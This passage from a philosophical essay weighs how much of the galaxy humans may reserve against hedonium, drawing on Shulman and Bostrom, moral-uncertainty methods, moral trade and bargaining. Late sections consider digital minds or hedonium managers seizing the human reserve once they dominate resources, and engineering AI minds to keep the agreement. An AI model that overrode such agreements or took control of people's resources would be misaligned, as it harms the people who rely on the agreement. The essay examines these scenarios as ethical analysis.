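Shulman and Bostrom concluded that making the division more likely and both extreme policies less likely would be attractive. On their figures, a person with the ordinary human perspective should prefer the division to any gamble between the extremes that gives humans less than a 90% chance of everything. A utilitarian should prefer the division to a gamble unless the chance of complete conversion is above about 99.99%. But a utilitarian who can choose any of the three policies has no reason to choose the division, because it is only about 99.99% as good as complete conversion.

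If the resources are the Milky Way's stars, humanity's 0.01% is about ten million of them, or one for every 800 people now alive. Those stars could otherwise power 10<sup>32</sup> simulated minds. The next table compares this reserve with others, assuming that every reachable galaxy has as many stars as ours and that every star is as bright as the Sun.

| Reserve | Power for each person now alive | Part of all reachable stars | Simulated minds displaced |
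|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 watts each | 10<sup>4</sup> watts | 10<sup>−34</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| The Sun | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts | 5 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 0.01% of the Milky Way | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts | 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> watts | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| 0.01% of everything reachable | 10<sup>34</sup> watts | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>42</sup> |

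The 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison comes to two million galaxies when applied to everything reachable. The first four reserves are all very small fractions of the total, but the fourth displaces 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> times as many minds as the first. Anyone who thinks that people may keep something therefore still has to say how much and why.

### A personal prerogative

Scheffler's prerogative could justify 10,000 watts each if people could count their own welfare *k* = 250 times as heavily as a stranger's. Someone who holds one 800th of a star displaces about 10<sup>22</sup> minds. If the holder is no happier than one of those minds, *k* has to be 10<sup>22</sup>, ten million times an earlier figure that was already too high to believe. Even if the share made the holder's life a billion times better than a simulated one, *k* would have to be 10<sup>13</sup>.

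A prerogative is also an awkward defence for the programmer in Haggstrom's example, because it lets each agent give extra weight only to their own interests. It might allow the programmer to reserve a star for personal use, but it gives no extra weight to the welfare of the other eight billion people, who are strangers to the programmer.

Mogensen notes that Scheffler's original proposal covers an agent's projects and commitments as well as their welfare. The programmer could therefore reserve a share for people if humanity's survival were one of their personal projects. This would protect people only if the programmer happened to care about them, since a programmer who preferred marble statues could use the same prerogative to reserve the Milky Way for statues.

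### A limit on sacrifice

Another defence accepts a duty to promote pleasure but limits how much anyone has to give up for it. Economists met a smaller version of this problem when they asked how much a society should save for later generations. In a simple model that Mogensen describes, the best share of output to save is roughly

(r − δ)/(ηr),

where r is the return on savings, δ is the chance of extinction in each period, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% and η = 1, people should save about 97.5% of everything they produce. Nobody in the model is poor or in danger. The demand arises simply because what people save can benefit so many generations.

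Raising η to 2 halves the savings rate to about 49%, but it also requires the rich to give up more for the poor. A person who consumes $36,000 a year should then give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1% fall in the consumption of someone who has only $360. The holders of a reserved share would face this kind of demand, since they would be immensely rich compared with any new mind just starting out.

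Parfit suggested limiting the sacrifice directly. A limit has an important advantage over Scheffler's *k*, which has to rise with the number of minds on the other side. If morality cannot require people to give up their lives for hedonium, it makes no difference whether their deaths would make room for 10<sup>12</sup> minds or 10<sup>42</sup>.

The size of the reserve that the limit protects depends on what counts as a sacrifice. If sacrifices are measured against people's lives today, they lose nothing by going without a star they never had. The limit then protects their lives and whatever sustains them, which is not much more than the first row of the table. Sacrifices could also be measured against the best life people could have had with the whole Milky Way. If nobody has to give up more than a tenth of that life, and extra resources never lose their value, people may keep 90% of the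 galaxy. On the logarithmic curve they may keep 0.4%, and on the steepest curve considered earlier, each person may keep about ten times the energy an American uses now. The first baseline seems more natural, because few people would call missing out on most of a galaxy a sacrifice.

### The claims of those already here

The programmer could adopt a moderate person-affecting view, which Shulman and Bostrom mention, and give everyone who already exists extra weight but not absolute priority. Under this view, unlike under a prerogative, a stranger could reserve stars on humanity's behalf. But the weight would have to be as large as *k*, so any plausible weight would again support only a small reserve.

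Shulman and Bostrom also compare humanity's position with that of minorities whose needs are expensive to meet. Most people think it is acceptable to protect the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family, even though the money could do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom think a privileged position for humans could be defensible in a similar way, at least as a practical compromise, whether or not the correct moral theory would recommend it. The comparison is good, but it supports a modest reserve better than it supports keeping a whole galaxy, because protecting rhinos does not involve setting aside a continent for them.

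In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) defend a division in which Earth and its surroundings remain for humans and other Earth life, while the rest of the accessible cosmos goes to whatever has the greatest moral value. They suggest this might be the best outcome, not merely a compromise. Preserving something may have value of its own, and a living planet may be more worth preserving than a lifeless one. If so, conversion could be an improvement everywhere except Earth. This is true only if Earth's continued existence is worth more than all the hedonium the Sun could power. They find the case for their division strong but concede that they cannot definitively reject the argument for converting Earth too.

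If people's claim to the galaxy depends on the value of what they have already made or lived with, it covers the Solar System at most. Baum and Owe note that human beings have launched only five interstellar probes and have otherwise done little more than observe what lies beyond the Solar System.

If being there first entitles humans to a share, it also entitles others to one. Baum and Owe imagine that those converting the cosmos discover a better method after finishing the nearest regions. They would then have to decide whether to replace their first creations, just as they once had to decide whether to replace us. Baum and Owe propose leaving the first region alone and using the better method further out. Each later improvement could add another ring of outdated hedonium around the Earth. Planets with life might need reserves as well.

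People also have a claim to a share because of the risk they bear. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If other people build a superintelligence that might kill everyone, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits. Nobody can compensate her if the project kills her, so her compensation has to come from the futures in which it succeeds. The same is true for everyone else alive at the time.

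This may be the best reason for giving a share to people now alive in particular, but compensating them for the danger would not require much. Suppose that someone with L years left faces a chance p of immediate death. If every year of life is worth the same, the person breaks even if success adds pL/(1 − p) years to their life. For a person with 40 years left, that is about four and a half years at a 10% risk and 40 years at a 50% risk. A person could live that long on a few thousand watts. The girl could claim a star only if she had a right to a fair part of the gains as well as to compensation.

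### Who holds the share

The reason for a reserve affects who should own it. Compensation for risk belongs to the individuals who ran the risk. If the purpose is to preserve humanity or life on Earth, no individual needs to own any of the reserve. Bostrom's preserve is also for nonhuman animals and posthumans, so human beings could not treat all of it as theirs.

There is some reason to give each person a separate part of the reserve instead of leaving it all under a common authority. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. A common reserve might leave many people with no control over the resources that keep them alive.

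If the reserve were divided equally among everyone now alive, people born later would get only what others gave or left to them. But if every newcomer got an equal part too, population growth would quickly use up any reserve. At 10,000 watts each, ten million stars could support about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> people. A population of eight billion growing by 1% a year would reach that limit in about 4,600 years, even if travel between the stars took no time. The whole Milky Way, with ten thousand times as many stars, would last only about 900 years longer. Long before then, each person's part would be far too small for the billion-year lives that were supposed to make the reserve acceptable.

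Digital persons could use up a reserved share much sooner. Someone who held one 800th of a star and doubled their copies every year, at 40 watts a copy, would be using all the power from that share in 73 years. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If digital minds qualified and multiplied fast enough, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the authorities instead spent the money where it bought the most life, they would fund a year for a digital mind before a day for a human.

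Their suggestions for limiting reproduction would help here. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or the authorities might issue a fixed number of permits. Another option is to let people divide their own part among their descendants, so that a large family, or someone with many copies, would reduce only its own wealth. But a child with a trillion relatives would then inherit far less than a neighbour's only child, through no fault of their own. That difference would be hard to justify to the poorer child if the reserve still had unused stars.

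Letting people sell their parts raises a similar problem. A person who already has all the energy they can enjoy might sell the rest to someone who wants more hedonium. The sale would benefit them both, but it might not benefit the seller's great-grandchildren. If the reserve exists to provide for later generations, its present holders should not be free to sell all of it.

More inhabitants could also mean more suffering. Mogensen considers the view that adding happy lives is neutral but adding lives not worth living is bad. On that view, forgoing the hedonium's pleasure isn't bad, but adding any miserable life inside the reserve is. Mogensen's example is infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills about one in 320,000 American children and may make their lives not worth living. If a reserve of ten million stars held 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> people and the rate stayed the same, about 10<sup>24</sup>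 of them would die of it. A civilisation that could settle those stars would presumably have cured the disease, but even very rare forms of misery would affect enormous numbers of people in a population that large.

A participant in Grace's reading group noticed that a spatial compromise might fail because some people value noble struggle while others care only about preventing suffering, and separating them by millions of light years would not make the suffering any less bad. Those who care only about preventing suffering could accept a reserve more easily if its inhabitants limited their numbers and made sure that every life in it was worth living.

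## Agreeing on a share and keeping the agreement

A utilitarian and a contractualist who cannot persuade each other about hedonium may still be able to agree on how to divide the galaxy. Someone who finds both views partly convincing faces a similar problem in deciding how to divide it.

### When the largest stakes win

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true might weigh the theories by their probabilities, as one can weigh possible outcomes when unsure whether it will rain. They would multiply the value of an act according to each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) applies this method to theories that disagree about how many people there should be. It shows that as the number of possible lives grows, the method increasingly favours the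 option with the greatest sum of welfare, even for someone who thinks that the total view is probably false.

In one of their examples, people now alive can settle 100,000 planets by accepting a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Each colony has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and lasts for 200,000 years. Measured in years of life for everyone on Earth, settlement adds 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 200,000, or a billion units, and loses 10. The total view includes both the gain and the loss, while a person-affecting view includes only the loss. Someone torn between the two views should therefore support settlement unless the total view has less than about a 1 in 100 million chance of being true.

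That calculation assumes that both views place the same value on a benefit to an existing person. On the same assumption, even a modest reserve for human beings is hard to defend. Let it be worth 1 unit, on either view, to keep one existing person alive on 10,000 watts. The same energy could run 250 simulated minds, and if each is as well off as the person, replacing the person with them is a gain of 249 on the total view and a loss of 1 on the person-affecting view. If p is the probability of the total view, replacement has the higher expected value when

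249p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is above 0.4%. Greaves and Ord think that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and its close relatives at least 1%.

The method can also lead to the opposite extreme. Greaves and Ord show that a critical-level utilitarian who is unsure how good a new life must be to improve the world should act as if the critical level were the average of the possible levels, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gave an 80% probability to a level of zero and 20% to a level of 100 would use a level of 20. Adding a hedonium mind with a welfare of 10 would then count as making the world worse, and filling the galaxy with such minds would count as a catastrophe.

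Greaves and Ord do not insist that everyone accept such results. They agree that a minute credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire should not determine what anyone does. They find their own examples less troubling, partly because settling planets overrides only mild preferences. Killing everyone to make hedonium overrides much stronger ones, so a reader who accepts their conclusion about planets could still reject the method here. Their analysis also covers only which outcomes are better, so the calculation cannot include the objection of a contractualist who accepts the utilitarian ranking but opposes the killing.

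Another way to compare the theories is to score each one's best option as 1 and its worst as 0, so that neither outweighs the other merely because its numbers are larger. This method is much more favorable to people. Suppose that people's benefit from a share x of the galaxy is x/(x + 0.0001), as in the earlier bargain with an engineer, and that the utilitarian score is 1 − x. Someone who finds the two views equally probable should then leave people about 1% of the galaxy. If they give the utilitarian view a 90% probability, the share falls to about 0.3%. There is no accepted way to choose between these methods, although the choice determines whether people keep hundreds of millions of stars or none.

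### The moral parliament

Bostrom and Ord proposed a method that does not require a common scale, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006 and Newberry and Ord (2021) set out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory does not get more seats if more is at stake according to it, but its delegates can give way on matters they care little about in return for support on those they care about most.

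Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else. Bostrom and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer the minority something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an unpopular option because a lottery picked it. A real parliament would soon discover the deception, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not.

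Suppose a person has 90% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in a view concerned only with people now alive. If the delegates fail to agree, they expect a 90% chance that the whole galaxy becomes hedonium and a 10% chance that people keep all of it. With the same benefit curve as before, the utilitarian delegates would accept any reserve smaller than about 10% of the galaxy, and the delegates for the other view would accept any reserve larger than about 0.001%.

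That leaves a wide range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, studied a standard way of choosing a point within it, the Nash bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement, with each gain raised to the power of the theory's probability. Here the product is approximately

(0.1 − x)<sup>0.9</sup> × (x/(x + 0.0001) − 0.1)<sup>0.1</sup>,

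which is greatest when x is about 0.1%. People would keep 100 million stars and get about 91% of what they could want. If failure to agree would instead leave both sides with nothing, the reserve would be about 0.3%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely compelling account of what imaginary delegates get if their talks fail.

They tentatively conclude that some version of the expected-value method is better, and two of their objections matter for the galaxy, the first of which concerns gambling. If people's benefit rose in proportion to their share, and failure left both sides with nothing, the Nash solution would give people 10% of the galaxy. But a one-in-ten chance that people kept everything and a nine-in-ten chance that they died would be an equally good solution by the same method. Hardly anyone attracted by compromise has that gamble in mind. With the steeper benefit curve the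 problem disappears, because a guaranteed tenth of the galaxy is worth almost as much to people as the whole.

They also object that the verdict depends on how many decisions the delegates consider together. If the parliament voted separately on each star, with no deals between votes, the utilitarian 90% would win every time. If it considered the whole galaxy at once, the minority could concede nearly all the stars in return for a few. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this problem too. Bundling every decision a person will ever make into one vote would solve it, but nobody could work out the result.

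The parliament can at least include contractualists. Their delegates would resist any plan that killed people but might not object to what happened to uninhabited stars, so the utilitarians could easily reach agreement with them.

### A deal nobody made

In 2014 the writer Wei Dai noticed that such delegates might bargain away much more than a few stars. Unlimited computation once seemed possible, but the best guess now is that the universe can support only around 10<sup>120</sup> operations. Dai imagined Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist, back when a limited universe and a vastly larger one seemed equally likely. Tom promises Eve his million dollars if the universe turns out to be limited, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. Tom is happy with this because almost everything he cares about is at stake in the vast universe.

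The delegates in one person's moral parliament would have made the same kind of deal. Since we seem to live in the limited universe, the utilitarian delegates should by now have given their votes to the others. A person who is unsure about ethics should then care rather little about filling the galaxy with happy minds, because even 10<sup>36</sup> of them are worth very little compared with what the utilitarians would have gained if the universe had been larger.

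Nobody actually made this deal, so Dai's conclusion depends on the principle that we should act as we would have agreed to act before we learned how large the universe is. Dai was unsure whether that principle is right. The result made Dai more sceptical of the parliament, but if such trades are forbidden, a person may end up choosing an option that is worse than some alternative according to every theory they take seriously. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

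The two sides can make deals that depend on still-unknown facts without relying on the disputed principle. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to be able to reach only the Milky Way or 20 billion galaxies. A utilitarian could promise people the entire Milky Way in the first case in return for one extra galaxy in the second, and would break even in expectation. People with modest wants would give up one galaxy out of 20 billion to avoid having to share the only one within reach.

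### Trading galaxies

Someone certain of utilitarianism has no other delegates to bargain with, but can still bargain with other people. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as an exchange after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to the cosmos in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In their example, most people want a "common-sense utopia" and a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get very nearly the best future they could have hoped for. The utilitarians accept this division because they would otherwise have to share much more, so unlike Bostrom's preserve, it does not depend on anyone giving morality less than full weight.

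Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes common-sense utopia as a society of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, on Earth or beyond it. If each person used 10,000 watts, they would together need about one part in 400 billion of the Sun's output. One star could therefore support everything in the description, and the Milky Way would be far more than they need.

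The trade works because the majority's view is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, and few resources are needed to get close to it. On the utilitarian view, value is linear in resources and has no limit. Suppose the utilitarians begin with 1% of the stars in every galaxy and the majority owns the rest. The utilitarians could trade their billion stars in the Milky Way for the majority's stars in all the other galaxies. They would end up with about a hundred times as many stars as before, and the majority would have the Milky Way to itself in return for stars it had little use for.

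But this works only if the majority really has no use for those stars. On the gentle curve from health economics, the Milky Way would be worth about 0.000002% as much to people as all the galaxies together. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that selfish wants can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want a larger galactic sculpture than a rival has. Rich people also don't reliably give away what they can spare. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the world's billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but give away about $50 billion.

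The timing of a bargain therefore matters. A person of ordinary means may be content to give up distant galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life. Once that person is very rich, only the wants hardest to satisfy remain, and these may be linear in resources. Utilitarians who hope to buy the other galaxies cheaply should therefore negotiate early. Sellers should be wary of an early deal, since they would be selling before they knew what they might want.

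### Two linear views

Trade offers much less when both sides want as many stars as possible. One group might want to maximise hedonium and another the number of human lives, with each owning half the galaxy. Any star that passes from one group to the other is a loss to the first and an equal gain to the second, so no exchange of stars would benefit both.

Both could gain only if they found a use for a star that served both aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such things hybrid goods, and give the example of a society that is both blissful and wise, which might please people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom. For both groups to gain by pooling their halves, each would have to consider the hybrid more than half as good as what it wanted most. Human lives are unlikely to pass that test for a hedonist, because on the earlier estimate they yield only 0.4% as much from the available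 energy as simulated minds do, even if nobody redesigns the minds for pleasure.

Sharing a moral outlook does not necessarily help. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but want to honour different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with Bob. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is most pleasant could be in Annie and Bob's position, and a galaxy that one considers ideal might seem almost worthless to the other.

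### If there is only one galaxy

If people cannot leave the Milky Way, they can no longer keep it and offer the utilitarians everything else. They would have to divide the galaxy itself, but the share kept for people could still be small. Reserving five of the Milky Way's stars would deprive utilitarians of the same fraction of what they could have had as reserving the Milky Way out of 20 billion galaxies. Common-sense utopia needs less than one star, so a bargain is still possible.

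The bargain is harder to reach with people who want more of the galaxy. Five stars would not satisfy someone who wants the galaxy left wild and the night sky untouched, and a compromise with that person would leave the utilitarians almost nothing. Supporters of the Saturation View might be equally difficult to bargain with. The view sets an upper limit on value, but on the figures given earlier, the whole Milky Way is far too small to bring value near that limit, so within one galaxy they would compete for stars much as utilitarians do.

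A majority might also refuse to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that majority rule could lead to bans on things that only a minority values. If most people found hedonium repellent, they could ban it everywhere, even around stars they would never visit.

### Threats

People who can trade can also make threats. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world would have been better without Alice in it.

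A hedonist with half a galaxy would be an ideal target for extortion. Someone who cared about neither pleasure nor pain could demand stars by threatening to make dolorium, the painful counterpart of hedonium. If 1% of all resources went into carrying out such threats and the rest into hedonium, and if pain and pleasure counted equally, the future would still have 98% of its possible value. If pain were a hundred times as easy to produce as pleasure, or mattered a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than an empty galaxy.

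Threats do damage even when nobody carries them out. Decent people may be less willing to make them, and could lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that preventing threats is very valuable even if it requires sacrifices, but they are not sure that all the parties would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that it would last. They say that they have not studied the problem closely, and that others are reluctant to publish on it because describing threats can make them more likely.

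Shulman and Bostrom suggest that any agreed policy should restrict highly efficient means of producing misery, even if this leaves human beings somewhat worse off. Utilitarians and contractualists could both support this restriction. Enforcing it might require inspections inside the human reserve, since a single star turned into dolorium would cause more suffering than there has been in all of human history.

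### Once the other minds exist

Both sides welcomed the division in advance, but it becomes less attractive to utilitarians once super-beneficiaries exist. Before then, utilitarians may need human cooperation and may fear getting nothing. Once the new minds control most of the resources, human cooperation may no longer matter, and the reserve's energy could still do more good elsewhere. Some supporters of the reserve, such as person-affecting utilitarians, may also change sides, because the new minds now exist and so count in their view.

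Hedonium itself might be harmless, because on Bostrom's description it could be unable to plan. The danger would come from the minds that managed it, or from other digital minds with a vote. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, democratic principles would give a large digital majority control over taxes and property, and so over the reserve. One remedy is to make anyone who copies themselves share a single vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom think people would adopt a rule like this if human beings could duplicate themselves, which suggests that it need not discriminate against digital minds.

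MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break. The expansion of space could also help enforce an agreement, because minds that settled in the most distant nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies could never return to seize the reserve, even if they later wanted to. Leaving the nearer galaxies empty would add protection, but utilitarians would lose a tenth of their hedonium. Distance would not protect people who had to share one galaxy with the hedonium's managers.

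Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. These minds would uphold its laws and institutions and give the same motivation to any minds they designed. Human beings would be safe because these more powerful minds wished them well.

The motivation to keep the agreement would have to be copied intact through a great many generations. Suppose that each generation lasts a century and has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the reserve. Over a billion years, or ten million generations, the chance that none would abandon it is about 1 in 22,000. For people to have a 90% chance of keeping their share that long, the risk would have to be about one in a hundred million per generation.

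### Engineered consent

Even if this worked, it might be wrong to build minds so that they agree. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would view similar treatment of human children. Few people object when parents and schools teach children to respect existing laws and customs, but editing embryos so that the children always defer to their elders would be much more controversial. Some philosophers think such detailed control over a person's inclinations is wrong in itself, especially when it bypasses the person's own mind and will.

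One reply is that digital minds may have no natural character that a designer could leave alone. Programmers have to choose some goals and training for them, and it seems reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. Shulman and Bostrom also observe that an engineered child might suffer if her implanted wish conflicted with deeper ones, for instance by feeling terrible guilt at disappointing her parents. A digital mind could perhaps have fewer such conflicts, or have only a weak preference for respecting human interests that left it free to live its own life.

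These replies may show that making such minds is permissible, but the minds' approval still isn't good evidence that the division is fair, because a designer could build minds that approved of almost anything, including their own deletion. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about digital beings designed never to complain, who might enjoy a kind of servitude that was still bad.

Scanlon's test is harder to manipulate because it depends on what someone could reasonably reject, whatever they happen to accept. A small reserve might pass without any engineered approval. If digital persons had 99.99% of the galaxy, each would lose very little by leaving the rest alone, whereas human beings would die without it. The engineered preference would then protect an arrangement already justifiable to everyone. But if the digital population grew until some of its members would die without the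 reserve's energy, their objection would be as strong as any human being's, even if a designer had made them unable to feel it.
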